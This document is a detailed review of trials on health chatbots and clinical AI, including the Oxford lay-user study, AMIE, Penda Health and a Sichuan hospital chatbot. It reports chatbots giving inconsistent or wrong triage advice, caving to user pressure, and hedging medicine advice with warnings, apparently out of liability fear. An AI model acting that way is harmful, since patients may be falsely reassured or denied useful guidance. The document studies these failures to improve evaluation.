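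UK adults from Prolific, an online research panel, took part between August and October 2024. The researchers randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that used its usual sources, mostly search engines and trusted websites. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, choosing what level of care to seek and naming the medical conditions behind that choice. The study continued until each group had produced 600 answers.

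| Group | Model alone: relevant condition named | Model alone: right disposition | Relevant condition mentioned in conversations with users | Relevant conditions per participant's answer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 |
| Control | – | – | – | 0.55–0.67 |

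When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group had significantly higher odds of naming a relevant condition, 1.76 times those of people using the models, and was also more likely to name one of the dangerous conditions the doctors had flagged.

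Dispositions did not differ significantly between groups. Across all groups, participants chose the right one 43.0% of the time, and they tended to underestimate the urgency. With 600 answers per group, the difference between any two groups has a margin of error of five to six percentage points. The trial could therefore have missed a gain or loss of about five points from using a chatbot, but it is very unlikely to have missed one of ten points.

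The contrast between 94.9% and 34.5% overstates the loss for disposition, the decision that matters most. The models alone chose the right disposition only 56.3% of the time, so a user who followed their advice perfectly would have gained about 13 points. The scoring of conditions also favoured longer lists, because one match was enough and wrong guesses weren't penalised. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and the models may well have named more. The comparison between chatbot users and the control group is better evidence, because both sets of answers came from people.

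### Where the information was lost

In conversations with participants, the models mentioned a relevant condition about 69% of the time, compared with 95% when they had the full text. The share of participants who named a relevant condition in their answers was lower still, by at least 34 points. Even if every correct answer came from the chatbot, only about half of the people whose chatbot mentioned a relevant condition named one themselves.

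Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and in only 7 of those 16 did the user mention further symptoms later. Doctors are trained to draw out such details. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that the models had the knowledge to ask for them but that training gave them no objective to do so, because it rewards continuing the given text and seeming helpful.

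Developers can partly change this behavior. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) compared an ordinary chatbot with one that Google had designed to seek context, using people's own health questions. The ordinary chatbot's first replies contained no questions 90.1% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the redesigned one. Users were more satisfied with the redesigned version, but this does not show that they made better decisions.

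Some of the models' replies in the Oxford study were wrong. In one conversation, the model recommended both an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly advised to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In two conversations, the model began with a correct suggestion and added incorrect ones after the user gave more detail.

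The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants were only slightly better than chance at picking the right suggestions. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often and its users named the fewest relevant conditions, but the confidence intervals for the three models overlap. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited the information they could get. One justified a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others used the chatbot well, including one who held back a detail to check its suggestions against.

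### Exam scores and simulated patients as predictors

Bean and colleagues collected 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions to see whether a test without human participants would have predicted these results. The models' scores on these questions were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models' help. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

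The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, instructed to play a patient without medical knowledge. These simulated patients chose the right disposition in 57.3% of conversations and named a relevant condition in 60.7%, well above the human results. Their choices were also far too uniform compared with those of real participants, who often disagreed when given the same scenario. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right disposition or none did.

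The simulated scores weakly predicted people's dispositions and did not predict the conditions they named. Each of those estimates rests on ten scenarios, so the trial could have missed a moderate relationship. The small number of scenarios less easily explains why the simulated results varied less than those of real users, so a developer who validates a newer simulated patient should check that its results vary as much as real users' do.

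### Whether the gap has narrowed since 2024

All three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on benchmarks but say it is unclear whether users would benefit. A GP who worked on the trial says in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer systems suggest the same problems remain, but does not name the studies. The ChatGPT Health test by Ramaswamy and colleagues used a newer product, but the researchers wrote all the messages, so it cannot show how well members of the public would do with it.

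A trial in China may show how often a tool turns a right answer into a wrong one, which the Oxford trial could not. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* (2025) enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025, but its registry entry gives no results. According to the copy of the entry at Syfrah (2025), a site that tracks clinical trials, each participant read one of 48 vignettes and gave a diagnosis and a disposition, then answered again after using either a DeepSeek model or a search engine.

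The Chinese trial excludes people who finish implausibly fast, but the cut-off is six minutes for the group using DeepSeek and three for the group using a search engine. Someone who takes four minutes is therefore counted only if they used a search engine. If hurried users do worse, the difference will bias the results in DeepSeek's favour.

No published trial appears to have repeated the Oxford comparison with models from 2026, so nobody has yet shown that the gap has narrowed. Newer models probably give users better advice. The six that Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested chose an acceptable disposition for about 80% of written cases, though the cases differed from those in the Oxford study and the scoring was more lenient. But the 2026 models tested on CARE-Bench seldom asked for missing information when they should have, so users who leave out a symptom are probably still at risk.

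The Oxford participants were also playing patients from written descriptions. They couldn't answer a follow-up question about the pain unless the answer was on the page, as someone who was really ill could. But their symptoms were set out in clear sentences, while real patients have to describe their own. Fear might also make real patients more or less careful. These differences could make the results better or worse than in real use, and only a study of patients with real symptoms can settle which.

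On the project's website, Bean and colleagues say that people are "better off using online searches or our own judgment". The trial supports the claim about searches for naming a condition but not for choosing where to seek care, and it had no group that relied on judgement alone. Ranji goes further and advises patients not to use public language models for diagnosis or triage. Chatbot users in this trial chose where to seek care about as well as people with a search engine, so on triage the same evidence would count equally against searching the web.

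### Google's trial of visit preparation

Chatbots may be more useful for helping people prepare for an appointment than for replacing one. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of preparation in the Google Health app with US adults who wanted to prepare for their own doctor's visit. All participants used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and only its hidden instructions differed. The control version answered health questions, avoided medical advice and kept a summary for the visit. Two structured versions also asked about the patient's situation, explained what was likely to happen at the visit and suggested questions for the doctor. The researchers pooled the results from the two structured versions.

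In a survey after 460 of the conversations, 73.8% of people who had used a structured version felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of the control group. The shares who felt confident about what to ask were 81.4% and 67.1%. Three primary care doctors, who had not been told the study's design, reviewed 272 completed conversations. They rated the preparation as comprehensive in 67.2% of the structured conversations and 50.6% of the others. Safety ratings were high in both groups and did not differ significantly. The model was the same throughout, so its knowledge cannot explain the difference. This fits the Oxford finding that much depends on how the conversation goes.

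The doctors' ratings did not correlate significantly with the patients' ratings. Tan and colleagues conclude that perceived helpfulness and clinical quality are independent, but their test was too weak to show this. They tested only whether any correlation was stronger than 0.30, so a weaker one could have gone undetected, and the doctors rated most conversations so highly that their ratings varied little. The result still gives developers no grounds for using satisfaction as a measure of quality.

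The comparison between the groups is also less secure than random assignment would suggest. The researchers randomised 5,960 people, but only 1,656 started a conversation, and the analysis covers 802. The researchers excluded conversations that were empty, unrelated to health, started from the wrong part of the app or held by ineligible people, which left 46% of the structured conversations and 37% of the control ones. Of those that remained, 35.2% of the structured conversations and 22.7% of the control ones were preparation for specialist consultations. The main results largely held when the researchers adjusted for this difference, but the groups no longer differed significantly in confidence about making the most of the visit or in willingness to use the tool again.

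The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show that either version is better than a handwritten list of questions. Evidence about the visits themselves is very limited, because only 59 people reported two weeks later that they had seen a clinician. Of these, 71.7% in the structured group and 69.2% in the control group had raised the topics they had prepared.

### Whether users notice a wrong answer

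A chatbot that inspires confidence is dangerous if people cannot tell when it is wrong. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions written as a patient might ask them. The physicians saw clear differences between the models in accuracy, urgency and potential harm, while the laypeople rated all three favourably and similarly. The ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. Ten laypeople with an average age of about 25 cannot represent the public, but the study shows why developers should not rely on users to report bad answers.

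Someone who ignores a chatbot's correct advice to call an ambulance can come to as much harm as someone who believes its false reassurance. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. Only 12 of the 63 had checked the information elsewhere, but fewer than half (30) had followed the advice. Both shares were lower than for search engines and health websites.

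People also judge answers by their tone and labels, which can be the same whether an answer is right or wrong. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), some participants trusted AI answers more because of their objective tone, while others became more critical as soon as they saw an AI label.

### Running a test with the public

Participants should resemble the people named in the product's claim. Bean and colleagues matched their sample to the UK population, but everyone spoke English and belonged to an online panel. Tan and colleagues recruited English-speaking Android users who already had a health app, and excluded people who were pregnant or had known mental health disorders. Recruiting through clinics, libraries and community groups, with quotas for age, reading level and first language, would reach more of the people likely to misunderstand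 the model's replies.

Some groups are hard to recruit for these tests. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (2026), a study in Nepal, could not adequately reach elderly people, rural residents or the most vulnerable young people, despite a targeted effort. It asked participants to write in Nepali, but several used English words or wrote whole questions in English. A test should let people write as they would at home, because a chatbot that handles only tidy Nepali or English will fail some of its users.

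Acted scenarios are the safest way to start because nobody's health depends on the answer. *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* describes how to choose cases that match a tool's intended use. Records of past mistakes can supply harder cases, as in *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events*, which used the cases of real patients whom earlier triage had misjudged. Next, participants can describe, in their own words, an illness they have recovered from. Researchers can then compare the advice with what happened, and bad advice can no longer affect the outcome. People with current, minor complaints can take part after that, with a clinician checking each reply before the participant acts on it.

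Before and after each conversation, researchers should record what level of care the participant would seek. They should report under-triage and over-triage separately. They should also keep the transcripts and count how often the user gave enough information, how often the model gave the right advice, and how often the user chose to follow it, so that the developer knows whether the model should ask more questions or give clearer replies.

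Researchers can easily collect data on what large numbers of people intend to do. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* covers 116,890 sessions on Symptomate, a public triage website, and includes what users said they would do next. But people do not always do what they intend, so a follow-up message is worth sending a few days later to ask what they did. Researchers should also ask why people reject advice. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), people in urban India read advice from two chatbots, one that followed medical guidelines and one that fitted local norms, then said which they would accept and why.

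A single session may miss changes in how people use a chatbot over time. The four-week diary study by Cao and colleagues is a useful model for longer tests. However, the researchers told participants at the start that chatbots do not replace professional care, which was sensible but may have made participants more cautious than usual.

Researchers can test whether users notice errors by planting some in the model's replies. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 people read a correct reply to an acted emergency and another 200 read the same reply with "call an ambulance" changed to "see a GP this week". If 80% of the first group and 65% of the second follow the advice they read, people are only slightly more likely to follow good advice than bad. A warning label that lowered both shares by 20 points would make users more cautious but no better at spotting errors.

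Participants should not know in advance that the study is about errors, and researchers must correct any false advice participants were shown before they leave. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), an experiment on risk warnings, told people only that it concerned general attitudes to using AI for health information. It also used prepared conversations, in which participants clicked "Send" to submit a pre-written question. This ensures that everyone sees the same reply, but it cannot show which symptoms participants would have left out of their own questions, so a full evaluation also needs conversations in which people write their own messages.

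Such a study needs about 1,550 independent answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in correct dispositions from 43% to 48%. That is more than twice as many as in the Oxford trial. The study also needs more than ten scenarios, because adding participants to the same ten provides little evidence about other complaints.

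## Supervised studies with real patients and the search for rare harms

After acted cases, the next step is to test a chatbot on real patients' complaints. Researchers can involve patients gradually by running the chatbot first on past cases, then on current cases without showing anyone its advice, and finally with patients who read the advice while a clinician watches. *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine* (Park, Jackson and colleagues, 2020) compares a staged approach like this with the phases of drug trials.

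### From past records to live use

Past cases are easier to study because the outcomes are already known. For example, researchers could run a chatbot on last year's calls to a nurse telephone line and look up which callers were later hospitalized. McKinney and colleagues warn against giving the model information from later in the patient's care, such as the antibiotics a doctor ordered for sepsis. A call transcript should therefore stop before the nurse gives any advice. McKinney and colleagues also suggest using consecutive cases, which include the unclear ones that a researcher picking good examples might skip.

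Mass General Brigham used shadow deployment, also called a silent trial, to check Epic's newer sepsis model with the scores hidden. This method runs a fixed version of the system on current cases in the place where it will be used, so it can reveal faults that tests on past records miss. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicted blocked kidneys in infants. Its area under the curve fell from 0.90 in earlier testing to 0.50, no better than chance, on live cases. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the mix of left and right kidneys and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for these changes, the model scored 0.85 to 0.91 on two further sets of live cases. The bad predictions had not affected any infant's care.

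*STEP* (2026) cites a scoping review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* notes that there is no formal guidance on how to run one, and researchers can still choose cases that make the system look better than it is. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* criticises a clinician-blinded study in which an autonomous primary care system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of 1,094 encounters. The study included only encounters about a single problem with a fairly definite diagnosis, so it left out patients whose doctors were unsure.

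A chatbot in shadow deployment also cannot ask the patient anything. It can read what a caller tells a nurse and choose a disposition, but the nurse has already drawn out the important symptoms. In the Oxford trial, users often left those symptoms out. To test whether a chatbot asks about them, and how patients react to its answers, researchers have to let patients talk to it. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a limited rollout at that stage, with careful monitoring and stopping criteria set in advance.

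### What DECIDE-AI asks researchers to report

DECIDE-AI is a checklist for the first small studies in which an AI system's advice affects real care, so it does not cover shadow deployment. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues developed it with 151 experts from 18 countries and published it in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (2022). It has 27 items, 17 of them specific to AI.

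Several of the items concern safety. Researchers should explain how they defined and detected significant errors, and how they identified, analysed and minimised risks to patients. They should list the errors and say how often each occurred, what appeared to cause it, whether it could be corrected and how it might have affected patients. They should also report indirect harm, such as a delay in care. Other items cover the system's version, how users were selected and trained, how often they departed from its advice, and how easy it was to use. If the researchers changed the system during the study, they should say when and why, and whether the results changed afterwards.

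Vasey and colleagues wrote the checklist for systems that support human judgement, but their definition of a user includes patients. They made a comparison group optional because early studies are usually too small to show a benefit. They say that following the checklist does not make a study good. For example, researchers can satisfy the item on how users learned the system by saying that they did not examine this and giving a reason.

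Much of the literature falls short of even that modest standard. Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well*, checked 19 studies of AI for glaucoma. On average, the studies reported 30.3% of the checklist's AI-specific items and 84.7% of its general ones, though some were published before the checklist was.

### The AMIE clinic study

Google's AMIE had already done well in consultations with actors. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between April and November 2025. The results were released in March 2026, and *The Lancet* published a version in October. Patients with an urgent care appointment chatted with AMIE by text up to five days beforehand. It asked about their complaint, then listed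 possible diagnoses and, on request, next steps to discuss at the visit. The clinic sent the transcript and a summary to the doctor or nurse practitioner who would see the patient.

A physician watched every chat through a shared screen and had to stop it if they were immediately concerned about harm to the patient or others, if the AI caused significant distress, if the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked. After the first ten patients, the researchers paused recruitment and read all the transcripts to check that the supervision worked. Of the 114 people who started, 100 finished, and the supervising physicians did not have to stop any chat under these rules.

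The supervisors stepped in with remarks three times, once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE for placing a past operation in the future. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which covers the *Lancet* version, reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats.

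Eight weeks after each visit, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's output reviewed the patient's records and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included that diagnosis, or something very close to it, for 88 (90%) of the 98 patients who kept their appointments. The diagnosis was among the first three for 75% of patients and came first for 56%.

For 52 of the 98 patients, however, the final diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgement and no test had confirmed it. Many clinicians had read AMIE's list before the visit, so AMIE may have influenced some of the diagnoses that the researchers used to grade it. Clinicians who had read the transcript said in 57% of their surveys that it had probably or definitely changed what they did. This possible influence is less worrying because AMIE's accuracy was still high for the 46 patients with a test-confirmed diagnosis.

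AMIE also wrote a management plan for each patient that neither the patient nor the clinician saw, so this part of the study was a shadow deployment. Three physicians rated each plan alongside the clinician's own, without being told which was which. Their ratings for safety and appropriateness did not differ significantly, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The study did not compare AMIE with unaided clinicians, because the clinicians could use AMIE's transcript. They could also examine the patient and read the medical record, while AMIE had only the chat. The blinding was also imperfect, as the raters guessed at the source in 84% of cases and about 70% of those guesses were right (59% of all cases).

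Google announced the *Lancet* paper under the title *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. The evidence for that claim comes mainly from surveys and interviews, including some with the ten clinicians who saw the most study patients. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that relationships were better than they would have been without AMIE.

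### Patients the study left out

Clinic staff had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care. The researchers also excluded patients who were pregnant, had a mental health complaint, had more than one main complaint, or did not have English listed as their primary language. Participants had to be existing patients who used the clinic's online portal. They also needed a laptop or desktop computer so that the supervisor could see their screen.

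These are sensible limits for a first study, but all these people would use a public chatbot. Pregnancy changes which medicines are safe and which symptoms are alarming. A person with chest pain may have only a phone and may type less on it. More than half of the clinic's urgent care visits were by people over 60, but only 39% of participants were known to be 50 or older. Supervisors noted that older patients often needed longer chats because they typed slowly and had long lists of medicines.

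The study's most important gap is emergencies. None of its patients went on to emergency care, and Brodeur and colleagues say that AMIE's ability to handle such cases in the real world "remains unstudied". *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* argues that a study with no cases from the "catastrophic tail" cannot detect a model that mishandles them. That is a good argument against releasing AMIE to the public on this evidence, though not against having run the study.

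Exclusions are also hard to enforce. Two people with excluded complaints, one related to pregnancy and one to mental health, still started a chat because the reason recorded for their visit was not what they wanted to discuss. If this happens in a clinic with trained staff, an app that states its exclusions only in its terms of use will stop very few people.

### How many clean conversations are enough

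Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* has the word "safely" in its headline. A hundred conversations without a stop are encouraging, but they can rule out only fairly common dangers. If harm occurs in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent conversations is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

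(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who reported operations without complications, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. They credit the rule to the statistician James Hanley. In published series of keyhole operations with no deaths or lost limbs from injured blood vessels, they found upper bounds on the risk of these harms ranging from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100.

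The table applies the same calculation to chatbots. Its last two columns assume that 2% of users have an emergency.

| Conversations | Upper bound on the harm rate if no harm occurs | Expected emergencies | Upper bound on the share of emergencies missed if none is missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 2 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 20 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 200 | 1.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 600 | 0.5% |

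A hundred conversations without observed harm are therefore compatible with a true harm rate of 3%. With only two emergencies expected, the sample provides almost no information about how often the chatbot misses one, and it has a 13% chance of containing none. The AMIE study had fewer emergencies than this table assumes because the clinic had screened them out.

Ruling out a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 conversations with no harm. Even a chatbot with half that rate, 1 in 20,000, would have only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 conversations without harming anyone. But a rate of 1 in 10,000 still matters for a popular product. If 300 million people each asked a chatbot one health question a week, it would harm 30,000 of them every week at that rate.

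The rule also assumes that all the conversations tested the same system. After 50 chats, Brodeur and colleagues switched AMIE from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because of delays. They expected little loss of performance, but each model had only about 50 clean chats, which gives an upper bound of 6% for each.

Finally, somebody has to notice the harm. If supervisors recognise only half of all harmful conversations, the upper bound doubles, from 3/n to 6/n.

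### Finding harms sooner

Physicians would need 15,000 hours to watch 30,000 half-hour chats. Researchers can learn more from fewer conversations by recruiting people who are more likely to have an emergency. If 20% of participants have one, 1,200 conversations would include 240 emergencies. If only 2% do, it would take 12,000 conversations to include as many. Researchers could, for example, ask stable patients in an emergency department to describe their symptoms to a chatbot after a nurse has assessed them, so that bad advice could not delay their care. But these patients have already decided to go to hospital, and may describe their symptoms more clearly than people who are still unsure. Researchers also have to measure the false-alarm rate in an ordinary sample, because people with minor complaints who go to hospital differ from those who stay at home.

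Transcripts should go to reviewers who work for neither the developer nor the hospital running the study. In the AMIE study, Google's parent company provided the funding, and some supervisors also rated conversations, though never ones they had supervised. Two reviewers who work separately can also estimate how many problems both have missed:

Estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

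Suppose reviewer A finds 12 dangerous replies, reviewer B finds 10, and 4 are on both lists. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 4 = 30. Together they have found 18, so about 12 have been missed. If both reviewers tend to notice the same obvious errors, the true number is probably higher.

Near misses, errors that could have hurt someone but did not, are more common than injuries, so a small study can measure them. The three remarks in the AMIE study give a rate of 3%, with a plausible range of about 1% to 9%, although only two of them concerned a possible emergency. Researchers should define a near miss before they start, and supervisors should record what they think would have happened if they had not spoken up. Researchers should also count technical failures. Five of the 114 people who started could not finish because the system failed, which could be dangerous for someone describing symptoms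 of a stroke.

The errors that matter most are the easiest to miss, because they happen to people who were told to stay at home. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot and 20 of them have an emergency. The chatbot sends 18 of those 20 to hospital, along with 100 others, and tells the remaining 882 that they do not need to go. If researchers follow up only the people sent to hospital, they will find 18 emergencies and calculate a sensitivity of 100%. To find the true figure of 90%, they need to follow up the other 882 as well. Following up a random half of the 882 would take less work, but there is about a one in four chance that this half would include neither of the missed emergencies.

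A telephone call after two or three days would catch many problems early, but it would miss people who are in intensive care or have died. Researchers should therefore ask participants at the start for permission to check hospital records and death registers. Brodeur and colleagues could review every patient's chart because all the patients belonged to one clinic. They also traced the two who missed their appointments and found that neither had come to harm. A company with users across a country has no such shared record. Follow-up on a larger scale has begun. Cheng (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* that Cotte and colleagues compared what users of an AI symptom checker intended to do with the care they actually sought. To count missed emergencies, researchers would also need to find out what was wrong with the users who sought no care.

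### Removing the supervisor

The supervisors judged what AMIE wrote as well as how patients reacted, so the fact that they stopped no chats is evidence about AMIE itself. But the patients had other protections that users of a public chatbot would lack. After each chat, the supervisor talked to the patient and corrected any errors. Every patient also had an appointment within five days, so a clinician could still catch a diagnosis that AMIE had missed.

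Patients may also have behaved differently because they knew a physician was watching. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that this made them less likely to challenge AMIE with things they had read online. Such challenges can make a model's answers less safe. For example, an unsupervised patient might press a chatbot until it agrees that their pain isn't serious.

Good supervision can also hide a dangerous error rate. If a chatbot makes a dangerous error in 1 in 200 conversations and the supervisor catches 95% of these errors, only 1 in 4,000 conversations exposes a patient to an uncorrected error. Without the supervisor, the same chatbot would expose patients to dangerous errors 20 times as often. Researchers therefore need to report the errors that supervisors corrected as well as the harm that remained.

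Clinicians can supervise a chatbot without watching every chat live. Brodeur and colleagues describe Alan Health's chatbot, whose replies a physician must rate within 15 minutes, and a therapy chatbot called Therabot, whose researchers monitored all its responses and contacted patients when something went wrong. One clinician can oversee more conversations this way, but a correction may arrive after the patient has acted on the advice. A 15-minute delay matters far more for someone having a stroke than for someone asking about cough medicine. A developer could therefore relax live supervision first for complaints where a late correction still helps, and keep following up the people who were told to stay at home. Brodeur and colleagues want further studies of unscreened patients in real clinics before AI systems make decisions on their own.

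## Randomised trials that measure what happens to patients

A supervised study without a comparison group can show that a tool is fit to try on more people, but not that it makes them healthier. To show that, researchers need to randomise people and track their health. Few have done this with language models, and the trial that measured patient outcomes most carefully tested a tool that advises clinicians rather than patients.

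### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. AI Consult is a tool built into Penda's electronic record. When an officer finishes a field such as the history, diagnosis or prescription, a language model (GPT-4o) checks the entry and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Officers can reject its advice. Patients never see the tool, so studies of it can't show what happens when patients read a model's advice.

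*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without a tool called AI Consult. Independent physicians who reviewed notes from the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool, or about one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits. But when Penda phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could easily explain. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

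In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues measured what happened to patients when clinical officers used a nearly identical version of the tool. Between April and July 2025, they randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. This is a cluster-randomised trial, because all of an officer's patients belong to the same group. Randomising individual patients would have made the tool's effect harder to detect, because officers could have applied what they learned from the tool to control patients.

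Research assistants who didn't know which group each patient was in phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. A panel of family physicians, also blinded, then decided which patients had a treatment failure. Treatment failure meant coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or having a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death.

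Experts again preferred the notes written with the tool, which had about 70% higher odds of a better rating for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness. But treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for officer and clinic, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 favours the tool, so the adjusted result leans towards benefit, although the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool.

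### Why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions

The likely reason is that the two groups came from different clinics. Agweyu and colleagues describe randomising officers in blocks but don't mention balancing the groups within each clinic. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and 24 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If the clinics that supplied most of the tool's patients had sicker patients, the tool's group could have more failures even if the tool helped at every clinic.

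An invented example with two clinics shows how this works.

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 72 of 3,000 (2.4%) |
| Clinic B, healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 60 of 4,000 (1.5%) | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) |

The tool prevents a fifth of failures in each clinic, but the overall failure rate is higher among its patients because three-quarters of them attend clinic A. An adjusted analysis avoids this problem by comparing patients within the same clinic. In the real trial, estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average of all of them, which makes this agreement weaker evidence. The adjusted odds ratio is still more trustworthy than the raw percentages, though balancing the groups within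 clinics from the start would have been better.

The researchers' central estimate is 5 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, but the result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer to 1 more. Five fewer would be a worthwhile benefit from a model that costs about four US cents per patient. Penda sees more than 1,000 patients a day, so the model would avoid about five failures daily. The abstract's statement that the tool "did not reduce treatment failure" is therefore too strong. The trial did not show a reduction, but the researchers had designed it to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could have missed a smaller benefit.

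Agweyu and colleagues also call the tool safe in their abstract, but the data support this only weakly. Fourteen patients with the tool and 17 without it died or went into hospital. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.30 to 1.94, so the trial could not rule out a near doubling of the odds of these events. Agweyu and colleagues say that the absence of a difference is not evidence of equal safety.

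### Better notes without better care

The notes may have improved more than the care did, which could explain the gap between notes and outcomes. Officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the records that the experts graded. The researchers found no clear improvement in specific actions, such as correct antibiotic use in patients with fever or new diagnoses of high blood pressure, although some of these comparisons involved few patients.

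*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker saw each patient and wrote a care plan, then revised it after reading a model's feedback. A physician examined the same patient, gave the actual treatment, and later rated both plans. For 491 of the 660 patients, the physician saw the plans in random order and did not know which had been revised. A software error had fixed the order for the rest, so the researchers left those patients out of the ratings.

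The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after reading the feedback. Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The feedback led health workers to drop malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add tests for urinary infection and anaemia that came back negative. They did not detect significantly more cases.

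The fall in errors that Korom and colleagues reported is weaker evidence of better care than it first appears, because a well-written plan can rest on a poor examination, and someone who reads only the note can't tell what the health worker missed. The Nigerian study can't show whether patients would have been healthier, because the researchers didn't let the feedback affect treatment. It does show that blinded expert review can favour a tool that physicians at the bedside find unhelpful.

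The Kenyan officers also left much of the advice unused. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judged 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers fully followed 19.5% of the 1,000 alerts, partly followed 57.3% and rejected the rest. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out that many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, and that even real improvements in reasoning may change outcomes too little to measure.

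### A chatbot for patients before a hospital visit

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, ran the largest randomised trial so far of a chatbot that patients use themselves. They randomised online appointments at a public hospital in Sichuan, China, in June 2025. Half of the patients who booked with 117 participating doctors received a link to the chatbot, on average about a day before the visit. The chatbot asked about their symptoms, gave general information and reminded them to follow their doctor's recommendations. The analysis covers 11,666 completed visits. Patients who received the link used the chatbot before 17.1% of their visits.

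The chatbot was more cautious about medicines than about tests. It attached warnings to about 70% of its mentions of general medicines and 88% of its mentions of antibiotics, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to developers' fear of liability, since a recommended drug can injure someone while the cost of a needless test falls on others. They have no direct evidence of this motive. Patients' care also shifted in the same direction as the advice. Offering the chatbot reduced the share of visits with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87%, and increased the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from about 23%. Total spending did not change significantly.

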